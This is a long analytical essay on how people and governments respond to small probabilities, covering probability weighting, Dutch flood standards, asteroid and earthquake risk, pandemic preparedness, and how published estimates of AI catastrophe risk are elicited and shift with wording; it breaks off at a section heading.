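People seem to respond even less to differences in probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students what they would pay to avoid a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a loss of $20, the medians were $1 and $18. Lowering the probability from 99% to 1% was worth about $17 to students facing the loss but only $3 to those facing the shock. The shocks were hypothetical and each student answered only one version, but the contrast is too large to dismiss.

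The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to pay too little attention to how likely a harm is when it frightens them. He asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read about a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others about 1 in a million, and half of them also read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold difference in risk changed the offers by much less than tenfold, and least among students who read the gruesome description. Sunstein worries that governments will respond to such fears with expensive rules against remote dangers.

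*COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* finds a related pattern in a decision people actually faced. The researchers let participants look up the probabilities of a vaccine's benefits and side effects. Opponents were the least sensitive to these figures and seem to have ignored them even after looking at them. But supporters and undecided people also gave too much weight to unlikely side effects and too little to the high probability of protection. This bias worked against prevention because the frightening outcome was a side effect of the vaccine itself.

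Fear may thus make people more eager to eliminate a danger without making them care much about reducing it. If the same is true of AI, a vivid account of extinction would raise support for a proposed ban more than for a safety programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. It could also lead people to support a ban that would achieve less than the programme.

### Taste, confusion or caution

Economists disagree about what probability weighting is. In the traditional view, w(p) describes a taste, like preferring tea to coffee. Someone with this taste understands that a risk is 1% but still dislikes it more than that probability seems to justify.

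Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), argue that much of the pattern comes from people being unsure how to turn a probability into a price. They asked participants how certain they were that their answers reflected what they wanted. Less certain participants had flatter weighting curves, and making the problems harder flattened the curves further. People who don't know how much to react apparently give a middling answer, which is too high for rare events and too low for common ones.

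Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, goes further by removing the risk. If ten of 100 boxes each contain $25 and the rest are empty, a lottery pays the participant the contents of one box drawn at random, while Oprea's riskless version pays the average of all the boxes, $2.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect the value of a certain $2.50. Yet people misvalued the riskless version in much the same way as the lottery, overvaluing it when few boxes held money and undervaluing it when most did.

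Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu replied that many of Oprea's participants had misunderstood the instructions. Among those who had answered the comprehension questions correctly, most valued the riskless version about right, but the usual pattern in lotteries remained. This seriously weakens Oprea's claim that the pattern has little to do with risk, but it doesn't affect Enke and Graeber's finding. The reply is less reassuring about the public than about the theory, because nobody tests whether newspaper readers understand a stated probability, and those who misunderstand it still buy insurance and vote.

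Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for*, suggest that probability weighting may be sensible caution. An experimenter knows the true odds of a gamble, but the participant may doubt the experimenter's honesty or her own understanding of the rules. She allows for a wider range of outcomes than the experimenter does, so she seems to overweight rare events. If both model the outcomes with bell curves, and hers is about 1.6 times as wide as the experimenter's and slightly shifted, comparing the two nearly reproduces Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve.

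Caution also makes sense when estimating how often a rare event happens from a short record. If an event happens 0.1% of the time, 100 observations will almost always contain either no cases or one, so the natural estimate is either zero or 1%, which is ten times the true rate. Peters and colleagues argue that a careful person who knows this will assume that rare events are more common than they appear in her record.

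Hertwig's participants were in this situation, with short records, but they did the reverse and treated rare losses as less likely than they were. That counts against this as an account of what people do. The argument is more convincing as advice, particularly about probabilities that rest on judgement. Suppose a reader thinks the forecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI is 95% likely to be right, but that there is a 5% chance the true figure is 10%. Her own estimate should be about 0.86%, more than twice theirs, so to the forecasters she would seem to overweight small probabilities.

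How governments should respond to probability weighting depends on which explanation of it is right. Baillon and colleagues treat it as a mistake and want health policy to help people judge changes in probability correctly. That would help someone who is confused, and better evidence would help someone who doubts the source. But a person who understands a 1% risk, trusts the estimate, and will pay a great deal to eliminate it may not be mistaken. If she isn't, a government that spends only according to the expected-value rule is overriding what she wants.

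## How governments turn a probability into a standard or a budget

Dutch law limits the chance of a flood behind the country's main dikes and makes public bodies responsible for staying within that limit.

For centuries, Dutch engineers built dikes to withstand the highest flood recorded at each site. In 1939, the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the yearly chance of the sea exceeding a given height fell by a constant proportion with each extra centimetre, so no dike could be completely safe. According to *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands* (Bos and Zwaneveld, 2017), another government engineer, Johan van Veen, warned that dikes in the delta were too low and badly maintained. His team had been planning since the 1930s to close off the sea inlets, but the size of the project, the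 war and the cost of rebuilding afterwards prevented construction.

On 1 February 1953, the sea broke through the dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. The government quickly appointed a Delta Commission, which turned to the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam for advice. Wemelsfelder's probabilities had been available for 14 years by then, so the flood probably prompted the spending, while the probabilities helped determine how much to build.

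### Van Dantzig's dike height

Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked for the dike height that would minimize the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods. He assumed that a polder, an area of low land ringed by dikes, either stays dry or loses everything. Raising the dikes by X metres costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k for each metre. The yearly chance of a flood starts at p₀ and falls exponentially as the dikes rise, at a rate α. A flood destroys property worth V, and r is the interest rate. In the simplest version:

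**total cost = I₀ + kX + p₀Ve^(−αX) ÷ r**

The last term is the sum that, invested today, would cover the expected losses of all future years. The total is lowest when the next centimetre of dike costs as much as the expected loss it removes, which gives:

**X = (1/α) × ln(αp₀V ÷ rk)**

Van Dantzig's most cautious values included existing dikes of 4.25 metres, a 0.38% yearly chance of a flood, and 10 billion guilders of property, which he doubled to account for deaths and disruption. With these values, the simple formula adds 2.1 metres, for a height of 6.35 metres. His fuller version, which allows for economic growth and for land sinking relative to the sea, gives 6.73 metres. Since it was rather pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once, he considered about 6 metres safe enough.

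Van Dantzig admitted that the doubling was close to arbitrary and wrote that the multiplier required "a decision by the responsible authorities rather than by scientists". For the 1953 flood, it implies a value of about a million guilders per death. But the dike's height rises only with the logarithm of the possible loss, so doubling the loss adds just 27 centimetres. Getting the initial probability wrong by a factor of ten changes the height by about 90 centimetres. People who disagreed widely about the risk, or about the value of a life, could still agree on roughly how high to build the dike.

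### From the calculation to the law

The Delta Commission recommended a yearly flood probability of 1 in 10,000 for Central Holland, the economic centre of the Netherlands. This was more than ten times the calculated optimum, which was below 8 in a million according to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The commission considered the calculation very uncertain, expected dikes to have some strength to spare, and thought that a flood would not destroy everything. On van Dantzig's curve for Hook of Holland, 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a water level of about 5 metres and 8 in a million to nearly 6.

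The Delta Act of 1958 put the first standards for the coast into law. Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* explains that only Central Holland's standard rested on a cost-benefit analysis. The Delta Commission set the other coastal standards by comparing potential flood damage in each area with that in Central Holland, ignoring differences in building costs. In 1993, a separate committee chose a standard of 1 in 1,250 for the upper Rhine and Meuse, and considered nothing stricter because earlier dike works had spoiled the river landscape.

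From 1996, the law covered all the main dike systems and required every flood defence to be tested every six years. If a dike failed its test, a reinforcement project followed and central government paid most of the cost, so nobody had to make the case for flood protection again each time.

A second Delta Committee proposed in 2008 to make every standard ten times stricter. The committee had not compared costs and benefits, though the proposal seemed reasonable because the economy had grown fivefold since the 1950s and the climate was changing. Kind's analysis found that stricter standards were worth the money mainly along the Rhine and Meuse, and that many coastal standards were already relatively high. The government accepted these findings. Bos and Zwaneveld put the required investment at €4 billion, compared with €12 billion for the tenfold increase. The €8 billion difference is a saving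 only if the government would otherwise have paid for the whole increase.

### The 2017 standards and their cost

The old standards specified a water level that a dike had to withstand. Since 2017, they have limited the probability of a flood itself, which also depends on how a dike might fail, for example when water seeps underneath it. ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, describes how the government derived them. Everyone behind a main dike is entitled to a yearly chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000, where

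**chance of death = chance of flood × share of people killed × (1 − share evacuated)**

Dividing 1 in 100,000 by the last two terms gives the highest chance of flooding the law can allow:

| Share of those present who die | Nobody evacuated | 90% evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (small, deep polders) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% (large, deep polders) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% (shallow polders) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

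A cost-benefit analysis that values each death at €6.7 million can make the standard stricter than this, but not looser. For six stretches of dike near Rotterdam and Dordrecht, the government also considered that a single flood there could kill a very large number of people.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 was a political choice, like the American decision to set the flood-insurance threshold at 1%. Bos and Zwaneveld report that a limit of 1 in a million would have required another €5 billion of investment, so politicians could see roughly what a stricter limit would cost before they chose.

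Central government pays half the cost of reinforcing a dike. The regional water authorities, which have elected boards and levy their own taxes, together pay 40%, and the authority that manages the dike pays the remaining 10%. All the main defences must meet the standards by 2050. *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), a letter sent to parliament in January, reported that 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike needing reinforcement met them after ten years of work. Finishing on time would mean reinforcing about 49 kilometres a year, twice the pace so far.

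The Dutch legal standards have created a measurable obligation, but they haven't guaranteed the money to meet it. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* estimates that the programme's measures, which also cover drought and extreme rain, will cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, against a budget of about €29 billion. The government's delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, said in September 2026 that total Dutch spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation must rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

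### Asteroids

The Dutch could estimate their flood risk from decades of tide records. No such records exist for asteroid impacts that kill a large part of humanity, so astronomers estimate how often they happen from craters and from the number of asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth's. In 1994, Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an impact over the next century. That is about one in a million a year, and many people ignore even much higher probabilities.

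Congress still acted on the asteroid risk, although at first it asked only for a search. In 1998, NASA committed itself to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. A 2005 law set a second target of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA reached the first target a few years late. It had found fewer than half of the smaller asteroids by the 2020 deadline, because Congress had not funded the telescope needed to reach the second target. That telescope, NEO Surveyor, is due to launch in 2027 at the earliest.

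NASA's yearly budget for work on asteroid hazards grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 and about $150 million in 2019. The last figure includes DART, the spacecraft that changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing into it. The stated odds alone cannot explain this growth, because the remaining risk was falling as astronomers found more of the large asteroids and ruled out collisions. In the same years, NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid, and in 2013 a small one exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than 1,000 people. Judging by the timing, both probably helped raise the budget.

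### The Torino scale and 2024 YR4

Astronomers have used the Torino scale since 1999 to rate individual asteroids from 0 to 10, based on the chance of a collision and the damage it could do. An asteroid at level 3 has at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of "localized destruction" and officially warrants attention by astronomers, according to *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*.

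The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, reached level 3 on the Torino scale in January 2025. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1%, and ESA's peaked at 2.8% (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*). NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) calls 3.1% the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The previous record holder, Apophis, had reached 2.7%, according to The Watchers (2025). New observations cut the estimated chance for 2024 YR4 to 1.5% on 19 February 2025, and by 24 February it was 0.004%.

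Estimated impact probabilities commonly rise before they fall sharply. Suppose the first observations leave an asteroid equally likely to pass through any of 100 places, one of which is occupied by the Earth. The chance of impact is 1%. If better data rule out 67 of the other places, the chance rises to 3%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. The next observations will most likely rule out the Earth's place too, and the chance will then fall to zero. If the estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3.1% chance of impact should miss, so the fall to 0.004% does not show that the earlier figure was wrong.

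The final notice from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) gives 1% as the threshold at which the network issues a warning. Passing that threshold led space agencies to examine how they might respond, while astronomers kept observing. These steps cost little and are easy to stop, which suits a probability that is likely to drop sharply within weeks. A rule that committed billions of dollars to a deflection mission at 1% would have wasted money in this case, because the odds stayed above 1% for less than a month.

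### The Nankai Trough

Earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 have struck along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, every 90 to 150 years. The Earthquake Research Committee, a government panel, publishes the chance of another within 30 years. China Daily (2025) reports that the figure rose from 60–70% in 2013 to 70–80% in 2018.

In January 2025, the panel raised its estimate of the chance to about 80% (Kyodo News, *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%*, 2025). Much of the apparent increase came from rounding, as the detailed estimate rose by only one percentage point, from 74–81% to 75–82% (Fortune, 2025). The panel said the change reflected only the time since the last great earthquake.

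The high figure depended on a method that the panel does not generally use for other ocean-trench earthquakes. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?*, the method combines the intervals between earthquakes with old records of how far each one raised the ground at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. A smaller uplift is taken to mean that the earthquake released less strain, so the next one should come sooner. The last one, in 1946, raised the port comparatively little, so the method predicts a short wait. Critics object that the records are ambiguous and that building work may have altered the ground at the port.

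Some also suspect that budget concerns kept the figure high. Keiichi Ozawa, a journalist at the *Tokyo Shimbun*, investigated the panel's deliberations of 2012 and 2013. According to Ozawa, seismologists wanted to drop the special method, or at least publish the usual method's result of about 20% alongside it. Disaster-management experts and officials objected that a lower number would make it harder to get money for preparedness. If this account is right, budget concerns influenced a probability that should have guided the budget. The account does not show that the higher number brought in more money.

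In September 2025, the panel published both results. It widened the old figure to allow for errors in the uplift data. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) gives the new range as 60% to 94.5% or higher. The method used elsewhere gave 20% to 50%. The Star's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough* (2025) reported that the panel stressed the danger itself had not increased.

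A 20% probability over 30 years averages about 0.7% a year, and a 94.5% probability about 9%, so a cost-benefit calculation would give very different answers for the two figures. But JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) points out that the official classification did not change, because both results fall in the highest of the panel's three ranks. According to Tokyo Weekender, the mayor of Shizuoka called the gap between the two results extremely confusing, and the mayor of Tokoname feared that the wider range would weaken preparedness.

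It is unclear how much the official probability of a Nankai earthquake has ever affected spending. A national disaster plan revised in the summer of 2025, when that probability was still about 80%, aims to cut deaths from the earthquake by 80%, according to The Star's *Japan alerts on megathrust earthquake amid rising Nankai Trough seismic activity* (2025). That goal limits the harm if the earthquake happens, and it would also make sense if the probability were 20%. Nobody can lower the probability of the earthquake, so a high figure is mostly a reason to prepare sooner.

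### When a number leads to action

The Dutch flood probability had the most direct effect on spending. Engineers calculate it using an agreed method, and each dike is managed by an authority with its own tax income. If a dike falls short of the standard, its manager must say what measures are needed. The asteroid figure also came from an agreed method and had a threshold for action. NASA, ESA and a third centre all put the final chance of impact for 2024 YR4 at 0.004%. NASA was responsible for the search for asteroids, but the search lacked an adequate budget for years and fell behind. In Japan, experts disagree about how to calculate the probability, and it doesn't trigger any particular spending.

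A few cases can't prove that these arrangements cause investment. The Netherlands is rich, about a quarter of it lies below sea level, and its people remember the 1953 flood. A country that badly wants protection may both pass strict laws and build high dikes, and it might have built the dikes without the laws.

Changes to a Dutch standard provide better evidence, because the sea and the country stay the same. In 2026, the infrastructure minister proposed relaxing the standard for the dikes on the island of Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Earlier assumptions about evacuating the Wadden Islands had been too cautious, and newer flood studies showed a lower risk of death in some areas. Under the relaxed standard, most of the planned reinforcement on Schiermonnikoog is no longer required. The minister argued that the country could not afford unnecessarily strict standards, because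 they would take money from dikes that urgently need it. Regional politicians had wanted a separate standard for the islands.

When a probability determines who gets money, those who gain from a higher figure will defend it, as Japanese officials allegedly did. Publishing the method makes an inflated figure harder to defend, because outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### Why budgets still fall behind

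Politicians may get little credit for preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal disaster spending by county. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief. Spending on preparedness brought it no detectable gain, even though they estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who wanted votes would therefore spend too little on preparedness and generously on relief.

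Healy and Malhotra inferred the spending's effect on votes from observational data, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, relief may have gone to counties that were already shifting towards the president's party. The $15 is also an average return on past projects, and the next dollar might return less. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a family remembers a relief cheque but cannot see the flood that a better drain prevented.

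The Dutch system reduces how directly flood protection competes for money with causes that win more votes. Water authorities raise taxes specifically for water management, and since the second Delta Committee's report central government has kept a separate Delta Fund of about €1 billion a year. But the deadline for the work is 2050, and a minister who lets it slip is unlikely to still be in office then. Costs have also risen faster than inflation, so the programme can fall behind even when nobody cuts its budget.

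Governments had many warnings about pandemics before 2020, some with numerical estimates. In 2018, the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers put the expected loss from influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's income. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, created by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in September 2019 that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. Most countries were still badly prepared when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

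The British government's 2015 risk register put the chance of an influenza pandemic within five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, or roughly 1% to 13% a year. The health department was responsible for this risk and had acted on the warnings. It had a plan and a stockpile of antiviral drugs. But the plan was for influenza, and Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, against which those drugs were of little use. The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

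The Dutch standards set a maximum tolerable risk from floods, but no law set one for pandemics. The country therefore could not be tested against a legal limit, and nobody was legally obliged to pay for better preparation if it fell short. An exercise in 2016 revealed serious gaps in the plans, but the government had carried out only some of its recommendations when Covid-19 struck. A legal standard might have sped up that work, but it would have needed to cover respiratory diseases in general to avoid repeating the mistake of planning only for influenza.

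These warnings look better in hindsight than they could have at the time, because people remember the ones that came true. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and critics called the campaign a fiasco. An official who acts on a 10% risk should expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten, and voters may well think the money was wasted each time.

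## Where AI risk numbers come from and how far wording moves them

Published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are people's judgements, because nobody can calculate the risk from physical data such as tide records or orbits. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys, forecasting tournaments and standing panels, and well-known individuals give their own in interviews.

### Surveys of AI researchers

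The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the round of autumn 2023, which 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues answered. The team randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

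| Cause and time span in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should not be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. The means differ less. If people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Adding the 100-year limit left the median at 5%, although anyone who expects some of the risk to come later should give a lower figure.

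The means are about three times the medians in two of the three rows because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts emphasizes the median, but someone calculating an expected loss who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean, which is around 15%.

It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

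### A tournament and its successors

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament included 89 experts, some of them in AI, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants wrote out their reasons and argued over them for months. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute rewarded participants partly for accurately predicting one another's forecasts.

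The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. It reported that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and still hardly converged. They also looked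 for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow the gap. Learning the answer to the best one they found would narrow it by only about one percentage point on average.

The sceptics still gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, close to the concerned group's 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. Sceptics who think the danger is further off have reason to fund long-term research but less reason to support emergency measures.

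Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of experts. In an early survey, it asked them what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress up to 2030 had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute corrected this after critics objected.

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Getting a single figure from this panel therefore requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

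### Individual statements

Individuals tend to be vaguer about what they are predicting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a figure of 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and former Google researcher, citing Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates.

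None of these quotations includes a time span. Bengio's 20% comes to 2.2% a year if he meant the next ten years and 0.22% if he meant the next hundred.

### The same estimates per year

The other figures can go through the formula for converting a cumulative chance to a yearly one. The events differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

| Who and when | Event | Stated probability | Yearly average |
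|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | All humans killed | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1.05% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.051% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 3% by 2100 | 0.039% |
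| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed | 2% by 2100 | 0.027% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.0049% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe | 0.12% by 2100 | 0.0016% |

Only Hubinger's figure exceeds 1% a year, the level at which American law starts to require flood insurance. Someone who ignored every yearly risk below 0.1% would dismiss the medians from the 2022 tournament and the 2023 survey. The superforecasters' and sceptics' estimates are below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, a level at which about a quarter of Dutch homeowners would pay nothing for flood cover.

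Forecasters usually give the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so people rarely see yearly rates. A reader who would ignore a risk of 0.039% a year may well pay attention to the same risk stated as 3% by 2100.

The period a forecast covers also matters for budgets. In Charles Jones's model, spending on AI safety is worthwhile only if the risk over the coming decade exceeds about 0.24%. If the risk is spread evenly over the forecast period, the AI experts' 3% comes to 0.39% per decade, which is above that threshold, while the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to only 0.05%. But the risk may not be spread evenly. The 2026 panel's medians for rapid progress are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards.

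### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, close to the experts' estimates.

In a follow-up, the organizers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. Respondents first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and of a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

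The 5% figure is 750,000 times as high as the 1 in 15 million figure. In a country of 330 million people, expected deaths would be 16.5 million at 5% and 22 at 1 in 15 million. At the official value of a life, the 5% figure would justify spending several years of the country's entire output on prevention, while the 1 in 15 million figure would justify at most $312 million.

The organizers changed both the format and the context, so we can't tell from their result which change mattered. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number from 0 to 100, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. To express a one-in-a-million chance as a percentage, a person has to type 0.0001%, which few people do. Odds written as "1 in X" are familiar from lotteries and make very small chances easy to express.

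The examples could have lowered the answers in two ways. They give people a scale, as comparisons with car accidents did for the risks of chemical plants. They can also act as anchors, pulling answers towards numbers people have just read. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is slightly lower than the probability given for a newborn becoming president, which suggests that many people used that example as a guide.

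Four groups, using percentages or odds with or without the examples, would be enough to separate the effects. A fifth group could see only examples of common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples act as anchors, these common ones should push estimates back up.

A response scale can distort answers even without examples. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley in which the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who chose it to mean no chance at all was counted as answering 1%.

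The lower answer is not necessarily better. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean that humanity lasts more than a billion years on average, and a 5% chance would mean about 1,500 years. Few of the graduates can have had either lifespan in mind. Most people probably have no settled probability for extinction and come up with one when asked.

### Whether experts shift too

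Grace doubts that the AI researchers who answered 5% actually believe the risk is tiny. As of October 2025, she knew of only one study that had found such a large effect. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, even though they must have come across other rare events in the meantime.

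Her point about whole numbers is weak, because the college graduates gave 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. Her point about further thought is better, but people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worried them.

Experts' answers to other questions do change with the wording. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It didn't give even odds for the automation of every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks. Researchers put the task milestone 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for the probability.

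These shifts change estimates by a factor of two to four. Wording could affect the experts' extinction estimates far less than it affects the public's and still matter a great deal. An effect a thousandth as large would lower an estimate of 3% to 0.004%.

Earlier estimates may also have anchored the tournament participants. Their background reading listed seven estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. The superforecasters saw the same list and still gave a median of 0.38%, so the list does not explain the gap between the groups, though it could have kept both from going lower. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and the true risk could be higher or lower than the tournament's figures.

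### Who answers, and under what pressure

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and those worried about AI might have been more likely to respond. The group tried to prevent this by paying participants and sending an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Its best evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed campaigners did not produce that figure. But people who have barely thought about a subject don't have much basis for any number, so their answers are weak evidence that the 5% is accurate.

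Selection bias is a bigger concern in the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding arguments.

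Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they no longer expect events to prove them wrong. Someone who thinks her colleagues all say 20% may also find it easier to say 20%.

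Social pressure can also lower estimates, since a scientist who fears looking like a crank may give a lower number in public than she believes. It is hard to tell which pressure is stronger.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on any of these figures. Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

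A sound theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid strikes. But the risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and no such theory exists for those.

That leaves personal judgement, which people may trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the two forecast different events, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher. With another common scoring rule, it would take a trillion.

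This objection is weaker than it looks. The number is so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of those questions are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors take even fewer questions to detect. A forecaster who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events expects about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. So people can test skill at forecasting rare events where there are many to forecast, as with equipment failures. The remaining difficulty is the lack of comparable cases, because skill at predicting equipment failures may not carry over to human extinction.

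Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer with a higher number. They suspect such biases persist because there is so little evidence that could change anyone's mind. Consistent with this, between 2022 and 2023 surveyed researchers moved their forecast for machines that outperform people at every task 13 years earlier, but their median estimates of extinction risk did not change.

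Readers may learn little from even a well-founded probability, because people disagree about what counts as low. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### What follows if the numbers are unreliable

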